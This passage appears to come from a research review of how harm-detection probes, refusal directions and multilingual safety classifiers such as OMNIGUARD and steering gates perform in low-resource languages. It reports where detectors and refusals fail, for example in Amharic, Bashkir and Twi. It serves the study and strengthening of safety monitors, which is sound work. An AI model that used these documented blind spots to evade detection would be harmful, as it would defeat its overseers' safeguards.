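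The harmful prompts that models answered matter more directly for detection. When Wang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, these prompts fell between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that the models had refused. Shifting their activations towards those of the refused prompts restored refusal in at least 75% of cases, in each of six non-English languages and all three models. A probe that scored prompts along the same line would probably give these prompts middling scores, so whether it caught them would depend on where the developer had set the threshold.

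Wang and colleagues call their analysis "downstream" because they studied the layer where refusal arises, and a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse. Weak separation at that layer could mean that the model did not recognise the harm, or that it recognised it but did not refuse. They also warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

### OMNIGUARD, a detector for many languages

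Verma and colleagues went beyond steering and built a detector, OMNIGUARD, which they published at the language-processing conference EMNLP under the title *MULTIGUARD* (2025). They chose its layer with the U-Score, short for Universality Score. For N English sentences with activations e₁ to e_N, and translations with activations l₁ to l_N, it is

U = (1/N) Σ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), where i ≠ j in the second sum

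The first term is the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation. The second is a baseline from mismatched pairs, like the one Wu and colleagues subtracted.

In an invented example with two sentences, the English activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both of the layers under comparison:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the translations | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | (12, 5) and (5, 12) |
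| Similarity to own English sentence | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Similarity to the other English sentence | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| U-Score | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The method would choose layer B. Verma and colleagues computed the score for 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, which are mechanical encodings of English, such as shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the average score for natural languages was highest at layer 57. The ciphers scored much lower, which suggests that the model often failed to connect them with the English meaning.

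Accuracy depended on the choice of layer. On four collections of toxic and harmless text, it averaged 64.4% at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. On Ukrainian text, accuracy fell from 73.1% at layer 57 to 51.2% at the last layer, which is close to guessing. These results cover only four of the 81 layers, so layer 57 may not be the best, but they agree with the other evidence against using late layers.

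OMNIGUARD's classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units. Verma and colleagues took 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and translated them into the other languages. They trained the classifier on about half the languages, 29 natural ones and eight ciphers, which gave roughly 103,000 examples. OMNIGUARD is therefore a multilingual probe rather than an English-trained one. It also doesn't depend on a single direction, because its hidden layers let it draw a curved boundary and treat groups of languages differently. Its success shows that activations contain usable information about harm in many languages, but not that a linear probe trained on English would find it.

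### How OMNIGUARD did on new languages and native text

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 53 natural languages, 29 of them used in training | 86.2% |
| 36 languages not used in training, 12 of them ciphers | 81.9% |
| Ukrainian toxicity set, written in Ukrainian (not used in training) | 73.1% |
| Thai toxicity set, written in Thai (used in training) | 68.7% |

OMNIGUARD's 81.9% on unseen languages is the best evidence here for transfer. It is probably an underestimate for natural languages, since a third of the unseen languages are ciphers, on which OMNIGUARD does worse. PolyGuard, a guard model built for 17 languages, reached 75.1% on the unseen languages after Verma and colleagues trained it further on the same 37 languages. Resource level made little difference to OMNIGUARD, which averaged 88.3% in high-resource languages and 85.6% in low-resource ones, while the original PolyGuard dropped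 from 94.5% to 79.2%.

However, these averages barely measure false alarms. Five of the seven benchmarks behind the 81.9% appear to contain only harmful prompts, judging by a competing classifier that flagged almost nothing and scored about 0% on them and about 50% on the other two. On such a benchmark, accuracy is the share of harmful prompts flagged, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. On the two mixed benchmarks, OMNIGUARD's accuracy in unseen languages was 72.8% and 71.4%.

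Over all 73 languages, the classifier's accuracy on the same two benchmarks was 76.7% and 75.1%. Those averages cover both the languages used in training and the unseen ones, so the gap between the two groups must be wider than the roughly four points the figures suggest. If every language counts equally, the gap is a little over seven points. That is a meaningful loss, but most of what the classifier learned carried over to the unseen languages.

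Many of the unseen languages also have close relatives in the training data. The classifier trained on Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian; Indonesian, which is very similar to Malay; and Swedish, which is very similar to Norwegian and Danish. Languages such as Basque, which has no known living relatives, would be a harder test, but an average over all 36 languages doesn't show how the classifier did on them.

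The Ukrainian and Thai sets avoid machine translation, but they test for toxic posts rather than requests for dangerous help. OMNIGUARD did only slightly better on the translated toxicity benchmarks, so its lower scores on these two sets don't show that native writing is the problem. The Ukrainian set appears to be evenly split between toxic and non-toxic posts, so OMNIGUARD's score of 73.1% is well above chance, although it had trained on the related languages Russian, Polish and Czech. On the Thai set, several classifiers that flagged very little scored about 40%, which suggests that around 60% of the posts are toxic and that flagging all of them would be about 60% accurate. OMNIGUARD beat that by less than ten points, even though it had trained on Thai.

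Verma and colleagues also compared OMNIGUARD's accuracy in each language with the underlying model's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews in that language. OMNIGUARD tended to be more accurate in languages where the model classified sentiment better, as one would expect if a detector depends on the model's understanding of the text. In some languages, though, harm detection was fairly accurate even when sentiment classification was close to chance.

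In one experiment, the text classifier was trained only on English and tested on harmful requests hidden in Python code. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to close to 100% after training on fewer than five examples of the new format. Such a fast improvement suggests that the activations already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the boundary learned from English was in the wrong place for code. The same could be true of an English probe that fails in a new language, but this experiment did not test other languages.

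### Neurons and pathways that languages share

Three 2026 studies looked for smaller parts of a model that affect safety in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified, for each language, the neurons tied to refusal both in that language and in English. Disabling these shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English by about 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling random neurons had little effect. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched six languages separately, rather than starting from English, for neurons that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This is close to the difference a probe uses. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the neurons found in each language were common to all six, whereas almost none would be expected by chance. Setting these neurons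 to their activity levels during English and Chinese refusals reduced harmful answers in other languages, from 20% to 12% in Qwen3-8B and by smaller amounts in two other models. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results for links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers.

Fei Shen is an author of all three studies, and they use the same benchmarks, so they support one another less than independent studies would. Their measurements also differ considerably. For the same Llama model and the same Bengali benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report that 73% of attacks succeeded before any intervention, while Miao and colleagues report 40%.

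Zhang and colleagues also found that training on English data alone did not reliably improve safety in other languages. It reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 30% to 7% in Llama on one benchmark, but raised it from 8% to 43% in Gemma on the same benchmark. Training on several languages worked much better, even for languages left out of the training data. In Llama, the rate for Bengali fell from over 65% to 15% or less without any Bengali examples. These results concern how models behave rather than how well probes detect harm, but the approach is similar to that of OMNIGUARD, which was also trained on many languages before it was tested on new ones.

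### From changing refusal to detecting harm

A detector has to give individual harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones. Strengthening a direction does not test this, because it shifts every prompt the same way and can cause refusals regardless of how the prompts originally scored. Removing a direction is more informative, because if a model stops refusing in German when the English direction is removed, its refusals must have depended on something along that direction. But harmless German prompts might also score highly on it, and an experiment that counts only answers to harmful prompts would not reveal this.

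Parallel directions are better evidence for detection. If the Swahili direction were exactly parallel to the English one, harmful Swahili prompts would score higher on the English probe than harmless ones, on average. How often the probe ranks a pair correctly also depends on how widely the scores spread. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98, and a gap of 1.5 gives 0.86. The directions could be perfectly parallel in both cases. They could also be parallel if every Swahili score were far below the English threshold.

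The direction that transfers well in these experiments is also a refusal direction, so a probe along it could miss many harmful prompts in Yoruba, where Llama answered 83% of them. A fair test of an English probe therefore has to score both harmful and harmless prompts in each language, including the harmful prompts that the model answers.

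## The view that the signal is present but its scores shift

When Qwen2.5-7B answers a harmful request in Burmese, it may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues favoured the first explanation because harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English. Aziz and colleagues argue for the second. They say the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in high-resource languages also separates them in Burmese, but harmful Burmese prompts score too low on it to trigger a refusal. If they are right, a developer could repair an English-trained probe just by moving its threshold for each language.

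Aziz and colleagues scored harmful and harmless prompts in every language, including harmful prompts that the models answered, so their study is a better test of detection than the steering experiments. But they computed their direction from ten high-resource languages pooled together, so the study does not isolate transfer from English.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues' set of translated prompts, to 23 languages, of which ten are high-resource, seven are medium-resource and six are low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

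| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The averages hide large differences within each tier. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili but only 54.9% in Burmese, and Llama refused fewer in Japanese, a high-resource language, than in Greek or Hindi. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there were unrelated to whether the prompt was harmful.

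Some of the replies counted as answers were probably useless, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count a garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. The drop from 87.9% to 43.9% therefore reflects both willingness to help and failure to follow the request. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of the low-resource judgements by hand and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labelled the reply a refusal and the human did not, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower. None of this affects the probe results, which depend on the prompts' labels, not the replies.

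### Good rankings where models seldom refuse

Aziz and colleagues then scored every test prompt along the pooled direction, at layer 15 in Qwen, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above chance. This held in languages where the models refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts.

The result eases the worry that probes along a refusal direction only detect upcoming refusals. Qwen refused harmful and harmless Amharic prompts about equally often, so a score that tracked only upcoming refusals would have ranked them no better than chance. The pooled direction must reflect some other difference between the two sets of prompts. That difference could be harm itself or something that accompanies it, such as alarming vocabulary, depending on how similar the harmless prompts are to the harmful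 ones.

In low-resource languages, the average score of harmful prompts fell in all three models. Aziz and colleagues tested whether this drop could explain the missing refusals by adding the pooled direction to the activations at strengths from 0 to 3. Refusal of harmful prompts rose in both high- and low-resource languages, but it peaked at a higher strength in low-resource ones. This would be expected if harmful prompts in those languages started further below the level at which the model refuses.

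### Shifted scores and weakened scores

When harmful prompts score lower, the effect on a probe can be negligible or serious, depending on what happens to the scores of harmless prompts. Suppose that in English the scores of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, written N(3, 1), and those of harmless prompts follow N(0, 1). A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means, catches 93.3% of harmful prompts and flags 6.7% of harmless ones. The table compares three possible outcomes in another language.

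| Case | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Caught / false alarms at 1.5 | Halfway threshold | Caught / false alarms there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | N(3, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0.983 | 93.3% / 6.7% | 1.5 | 93.3% / 6.7% |
| Both fall by 1.5 | N(1.5, 1) | N(−1.5, 1) | 0.983 | 50.0% / 0.1% | 0 | 93.3% / 6.7% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1.5 | N(1.5, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0.86 | 50.0% / 6.7% | 0.75 | 77.3% / 22.7% |
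| Only harmful scores fall by 2 | N(1, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0.76 | 30.9% / 6.7% | 0.5 | 69.1% / 30.9% |

If both sets of scores fall by 1.5, the English threshold misses half of the harmful prompts, but the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as it does in English. Moving the threshold to 0 restores the English performance. If the harmful scores fall to N(1, 1) while the harmless scores stay where they are, no threshold restores it. Catching 93.3% of harmful prompts would then require a threshold of −0.5, which would flag 69.1% of harmless ones.

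The missed prompts alone do not show which case applies. If only the harmful scores fall by 1.5, the English threshold also misses exactly half of the harmful prompts, but the gap between the two means has halved, so a new threshold recovers only part of the loss.

If activations followed the sum that Dumas and colleagues tested on simple nouns, harmful and harmless scores would fall together. The results that Aziz and colleagues report are less clear-cut: harmful prompts have a lower average score, and scores are smaller in magnitude. If the spread of the scores shrank in the same proportion as the gap between harmful and harmless scores, the ranking would be no worse and a lower threshold would work well, but if only the harmful scores fell, some of the signal would be lost.

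AUROC distinguishes these cases, but "above 0.85" covers a wide range. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in a language at 0.85 would be only about half the gap in English, and even the best threshold for that language would produce many more errors. In some low-resource languages, the scores may therefore have shifted and also separate harmful from harmless prompts less well.

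### Setting a new threshold with a few examples

The simplest repair keeps the pooled direction and changes only the threshold. Aziz and colleagues took a few harmful and harmless examples in a language such as Khmer and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on those examples. Thresholds chosen on data from high-resource languages were often badly placed, especially in Qwen and Llama, but one or two Khmer examples of each kind were often enough to move them into a useful range.

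With so few examples, this usually worked better than computing a new direction from the Khmer prompts. That makes sense, because a direction requires estimating thousands of numbers and a threshold requires only one. This method also matched or outperformed OMNIGUARD, the multilingual neural-network detector, after Aziz and colleagues trained OMNIGUARD on the same high-resource languages and fine-tuned it on the same few examples.

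Their full method replaces the single direction with ten and uses the result as a gate, a classifier that decides how to steer the model:

1. Compute a difference-of-means direction for each of the ten high-resource languages.
2. Stack these ten directions in a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes in a set of vectors, to get ten directions at right angles to one another.
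3. Measure each prompt's activation along these ten axes, which reduces the 3,584 numbers of a Qwen activation to ten.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those ten numbers, using the high-resource examples and any examples from the target language.
5. Choose a threshold, then freeze everything before testing on new prompts.

The ten axes form a rank-10 subspace. Because there are only ten languages, this subspace keeps every direction in the stack, including ways in which the languages differ. Using ten axes instead of one raised F1 in low-resource languages slightly, from 0.776 to 0.810, averaged over the three models and all numbers of target examples. The improvement was similar in each model. F1 varied more between models, from 0.720 for Llama to 0.895 for Gemma with ten axes.

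The full method does more than reset a threshold, because the regression in step 4 also uses the target-language examples. It is also unclear how step 5 chooses the threshold, because Aziz and colleagues use the target-language examples alone in their text but all the training data in their formal algorithm. The difference matters because the refusal experiments use 2,000 high-resource examples of each kind and at most 32 from the target language.

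Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. In Gemma, the gate had a mean F1 of 0.912 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 on other low-resource languages. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 in Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 in Llama. So one correction might work for several low-resource languages in Gemma, but in Llama, each language seems to require its own examples. Aziz and colleagues found no consistent pattern by script or language family.

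A threshold set from a few examples can also work well on average but badly for some samples. With one harmful and one harmless example, any threshold between their scores separates them perfectly, so the result depends heavily on which two prompts are drawn. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) measured this effect for ordinary text classifiers. With 20 labelled examples per language, the classifiers met a 90% reliability target on average, but the standard deviation between draws was 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 200 examples. When the calibration examples came from a benchmark's official development set, reliability on the test set fell to about 80% for Moroccan Arabic, whereas random splits of the same data met the target. A monitor that must raise very few false alarms needs even more harmless examples.

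### Using the gate to make models refuse

Aziz and colleagues used the gate to control refusals in the six low-resource languages. If the gate classified a prompt as harmful, they added the pooled direction to the activation to encourage a refusal. If it classified the prompt as harmless, they removed the direction to discourage one. They measured selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

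| Model | Unmodified | Gate with high-resource data only | Gate with 32 target-language examples per class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the 32 examples per class, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from about 10%. The gate was more selective with those examples than without them in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language.

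In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came from high-resource data alone, which was enough for a fairly useful gate. Adding target-language examples gained only about four more points in each model. In Llama, a gate with only high-resource data reduced refusals of harmful Khmer prompts from 44.8% to 25.3%. Refusals rose to 58.2% once the gate had Khmer examples.

The design of the intervention probably explains why Llama ended up below its starting point. When the gate misses a harmful prompt, the model gets no added push to refuse and also loses the direction that might have made it refuse unaided. If harmful Khmer prompts score lower in Llama and the threshold is unchanged, the gate will miss many of them and suppress refusals that the model would otherwise have made. A probe that only flags prompts would miss the same ones, but it would not affect the model's own refusals.

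Aziz and colleagues highlight an average selectivity of 54.5 with their method, compared with 33.6 for the strongest competing method they adapted to the same data. The unmodified models already averaged 34.0, so the competing method gave no overall improvement, and the gain over no intervention is almost the same. They also report that steering hardly changed accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. However, accuracy in the four languages tested was between 23% and 35% before steering, and guessing gives 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

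### Harmful prompts from other datasets

PolyRefuse is machine-translated, so Aziz and colleagues also tried two sets of harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, edited or written. MultiJail contains 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and includes local risks such as regional separatism.

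They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The best Gemma gate reached 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. Qwen's best gate with one example of each kind reached 0.893 on IndoSafety. Llama was again weaker, with 0.765 on MultiJail and 0.713 on IndoSafety. The gates performed worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, which people can ask about without the obviously dangerous words of a request about weapons.

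These results show that the gates can detect harmful prompts from outside PolyRefuse. The results are weaker evidence about false alarms, because neither dataset includes matching harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues paired the new harmful prompts with translated harmless prompts from PolyRefuse, so only the harmful half of the test was new.

Gated steering raised the refusal rate on IndoSafety from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Steering every prompt regardless of the gate raised it only 2 to 4 points more, because the gates missed just 5 to 6% of the harmful prompts. The gates had flagged most of the harmful requests that Qwen and Llama still answered.

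### Whether the gate or the model fails

For PolyRefuse, Aziz and colleagues broke down the outcomes for harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages, with the 32 examples per class in use:

| Model | Flagged and refused | Flagged but not refused | Not flagged but refused | Neither flagged nor refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
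| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic only | 31.5% | 52.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |

Qwen's results fit the idea that the model has the harm signal but fails to act on it. In about two thirds of the cases where Qwen still did not refuse, the gate had correctly flagged the prompt. The gap was widest in Amharic, where Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful prompts even with the push towards refusal, although the gate flagged 83.6% of them. Some of those replies may have been incoherent rather than helpful, given how the judge counted garbled text.

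Gemma shows the opposite pattern. It refused nearly every prompt the gate flagged, and 94% of its remaining failures were prompts the gate had missed. Llama's failures divide about equally between prompts the gate missed and prompts it flagged but Llama did not refuse. A model may still represent the harm in a missed prompt, since the threshold may be in the wrong place. Even so, poor detection limits the method, as does failure to act on a detection.

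A safety monitor can block a reply without relying on the model to refuse, so its developer needs to know the total share of harmful prompts flagged. After calibration with 32 examples of each kind, the gate flagged 84.5% in Qwen, 90.6% in Gemma and only 67.9% in Llama. The harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse were closer to the threshold, on average, than those they newly refused, which suggests that the signal was ambiguous for some of the prompts still not refused.

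### Ranking and calibration with English-only probes

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) provide more directly relevant evidence in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* because they test probes trained on English alone, though these probes predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem rather than whether a request is harmful. They translated 3,000 English problems into nine languages, including French, Swahili and Telugu, and fitted linear probes to the activation of the last prompt token.

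In Qwen3-4B, the English-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.729 in the other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained on each language itself. The difference in calibration was much larger. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the observed share of successes, was 0.125 for the English-trained probe and 0.031 for the probes trained on each language. This may be partly because Qwen3-4B got 71.6% of answers right in English and only 14.5% in Swahili. Probabilities that suited English problems would then be too high for Swahili problems, even if the probe ranked the Swahili problems well.

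Paganelli and colleagues later used such probes to choose the cheapest model likely to solve each problem. Rescaling the English-trained probabilities without changing their order closed only 26% of the gap to a probe trained on all ten languages. The multilingual probe also ranked problems better, an advantage this rescaling could not match. However, they fitted a single correction to data from all the languages together. A separate correction for each language, which is in effect what the threshold repair does, might have closed more of the gap.

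The same problem appears with a model's confidence in its own decisions. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a single threshold let gpt-6-luna handle 59% of English requests automatically but only 36% of Swahili and 27% of Javanese ones. The threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. When each language had its own threshold for the same error rate, English still had an advantage, so badly placed thresholds explain only part of the difference.

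Scores can shift even without a change of language. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared medical questions in styles such as textbook prose and colloquial speech. A threshold tuned on one style did not carry over to another, even where AUROC did. A developer who calibrates a Swahili probe on formal translations may therefore need to recalibrate it for the way people write in chat.

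### Languages where the English direction helps less

If the harm signal is intact in every language, steering strongly enough along the English direction should restore refusal in any of them. Faruna (2026) tested this in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* by holding activations at a set level along an English refusal direction. Refusal improved in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa without any labelled data in those languages. The method failed in Arabic in all four models and at every strength, although Arabic has far more training text than the other four languages.

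*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that Llama-3-8B refused every harmless prompt under the main version of the method for recovering refusals. Steering with a single sparse-autoencoder feature avoided this. The Arabic result is also hard to reconcile with other work, because Faruna puts the refusal rate of unmodified Qwen2.5-7B in Arabic at 11%, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5%. The two studies must differ considerably in their prompts or their scoring.

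Ivanova (2026) raises a more direct doubt in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut these figures to 1%, 41% and 43%. Some of the remaining harmful answers could be due to weak steering, since Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed stronger steering.

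Ivanova also found that harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct groups in Bashkir (silhouette score 0.046) than in English (0.356). The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially from the English one. This divergence is more worrying for an English-trained probe than the low silhouette scores, but the directions may be poor estimates. Removing the Bashkir direction did not make the model answer harmful prompts more often, even in Bashkir, which suggests that the direction captured little of what controls refusal in that language.

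A probe can still work when the direction differs moderately from the one it learned. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful English requests on four base models and applied them to later versions of the same models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the same kind of prompts fell by at most 0.011. If changing the language had a similar effect to changing the model version, an English probe could tolerate a similar angle, but perhaps not the larger angle that might result if the Bashkir direction were noisy or very different.

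### The strong claim and the milder one

Aziz and colleagues gave their paper an unqualified title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, but they end the abstract by suggesting only that "some low-resource safety failures can be repaired by recalibrating existing representations". In the appendix, they limit the PolyRefuse result further, to a mismatch between representation and behaviour on translated versions of the same prompts.

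Their evidence supports the milder claim. The models carried information that separated the two sets of prompts in languages where they rarely refused, and a few examples often made that information more useful. The title goes further because it treats representation as something a model either has or lacks. A model could represent harm in Amharic well enough to give an AUROC of 0.85 and still represent it much less distinctly than in English. That model would have both a representation problem and an action problem, and moving the threshold would not fully solve either.

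A new threshold can improve a gate even when its signal is weak, so the reported gains do not rule out a weak signal. Balani and Panda raise this objection and argue that PolyRefuse cannot settle the question because its harmless prompts are too easy to tell from the harmful ones.

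## The view that the signal itself weakens in low-resource languages

Moving a probe's threshold helps only if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Some researchers doubt that they do in languages with very little training text. They think the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ less in a language such as Twi than in English, or differ in another way, which leaves an English-trained probe with little to detect.

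Oppong and colleagues use "displacement" for the vector from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. If the displacement is shorter in Twi than in English, the two kinds of prompt are closer together, and any probe has a smaller difference to detect. A probe trained on English may also fail when the displacement has the same length but points in a different direction, even though a probe trained on Twi would do well. The evidence for a weaker signal often doesn't separate these two changes.

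### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA, a dataset that adds Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili versions to Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a chat model should decline. They ran it through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared each language's displacement with the English one. If r_en is the English displacement and r_t the displacement in the target language, then

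retained component = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The retained component is 100% if the two displacements are identical, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if the target displacement points partly the opposite way. It equals the cosine between the displacements multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so dividing it by the cosine gives that ratio. The table shows this calculation for the literal translations at layer 16.

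| Model | Measure | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | retained component | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | length relative to English | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | retained component | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | length relative to English | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | retained component | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
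| Mistral-7B | length relative to English | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The retained component is below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs, all except Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm that covers the four languages.

Most of the loss comes from a change in direction. Harmful and harmless prompts are 28 to 60% as far apart as in English, so the displacements between them would have retained 28 to 60% if they had pointed in the English direction. Except for Swahili in Llama, however, their cosines with that direction are between −0.15 and 0.14, so they are nearly perpendicular to it. A probe trained on Twi or Hausa might therefore do much better than these retained components suggest.

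### What a low retained component means for a probe

Suppose the English displacement has length 10 and the target displacement has length 5, with a cosine of 0.15 between them. The retained component is 0.15 × 5/10, or 7.5%. Along the English direction, the average harmful prompt scores 10 units above the average harmless one in English and 0.75 units above it in the target language. Whether 0.75 is enough depends on how widely the scores spread within each group. If they follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is:

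| Standard deviation of the scores | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.60 |

A retained component of 7.5% could therefore mean an excellent ranking or one little better than guessing. Twi in Qwen is close to this example, with a calculated gap along the English direction of 15.3 units for English and 1.3 for Twi. Oppong and colleagues do not report the spread, so the AUROC is unknown.

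When the retained component is low, the English threshold does become likely to miss harmful prompts in the target language. In the example, a threshold halfway between the English averages is 5 units above the harmless average. If harmless prompts score about the same in both languages, the average harmful prompt in the target language scores more than 4 units below that threshold. The developer would have to set a new threshold even if the probe scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

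Negative values are harder to explain away. In half of the 12 pairs, harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is below 0.5, and changing the threshold cannot raise it. But Aziz and colleagues studied the same Qwen model one layer earlier and got AUROCs far above chance in Swahili and Amharic, two languages with negative retained components. Their direction came from ten pooled languages rather than English alone, which may explain part of the conflict, but the choice of harmless prompts probably explains more.

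### Harmless prompts from different sources

Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different sources depending on the language. For English they used a prompt-safety dataset, for Hausa, Swahili and Amharic they used versions of Aya (a multilingual collection of instructions), and for Twi they used a collection of English sentences with Twi translations. The Twi displacement therefore includes whatever distinguishes Do-Not-Answer questions from ordinary translated sentences, such as length, topic and grammatical form, and the English displacement includes a different set of distinctions.

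Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm adds (3, 0) to the activations in both languages, so the signal carries over completely, and that differences between the datasets add (0, 6) in English and (0, −2) in Twi. The displacements are then (3, 6) and (3, −2), and the retained component is (9 − 12)/45, or −6.7%. Values like those in the table can therefore arise even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. PolyRefuse avoids this problem because it translates the same English prompts, both harmful and harmless, into each language.

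Oppong and colleagues also applied a logistic probe trained on English directly to the four languages. The probe was close to perfect on English validation prompts at every layer they tested. Outside English, the average probability of harm it gave to harmful prompts was often low in Hausa and Twi, higher in Amharic in some models, and highest for Llama in Swahili, where it rose in the later layers.

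The average probability a probe gives to harmful prompts doesn't show whether it works unless we also know what it gives to harmless ones. An average of 0.2 would be compatible with a perfect ranking if harmless prompts got 0.01, and an average of 0.8 would be useless if harmless prompts also got 0.8. This matters for Mistral, whose probe gave fairly high probabilities to harmful Swahili prompts even though the retained component was negative. That could happen if the probe gave high probabilities to Swahili text in general.

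### The missing control language

English is the only well-resourced language in the comparison, so the low values may not come from a shortage of training data. If German had also retained 8%, the cause would be the method or the change of language. Oppong and colleagues recognise that a control would help but say that none exists among open models of this size, which have had no explicit safety training in African languages. A non-African language such as German or Thai would have served, though, because Wang and colleagues found that the same Llama model refuses most harmful prompts in both.

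In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared 18 languages in four resource tiers, from English and Spanish down to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They started with an English refusal direction and adjusted it to separate harmful from harmless prompts as widely as possible in English and the other languages. They then measured the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along the adjusted direction.

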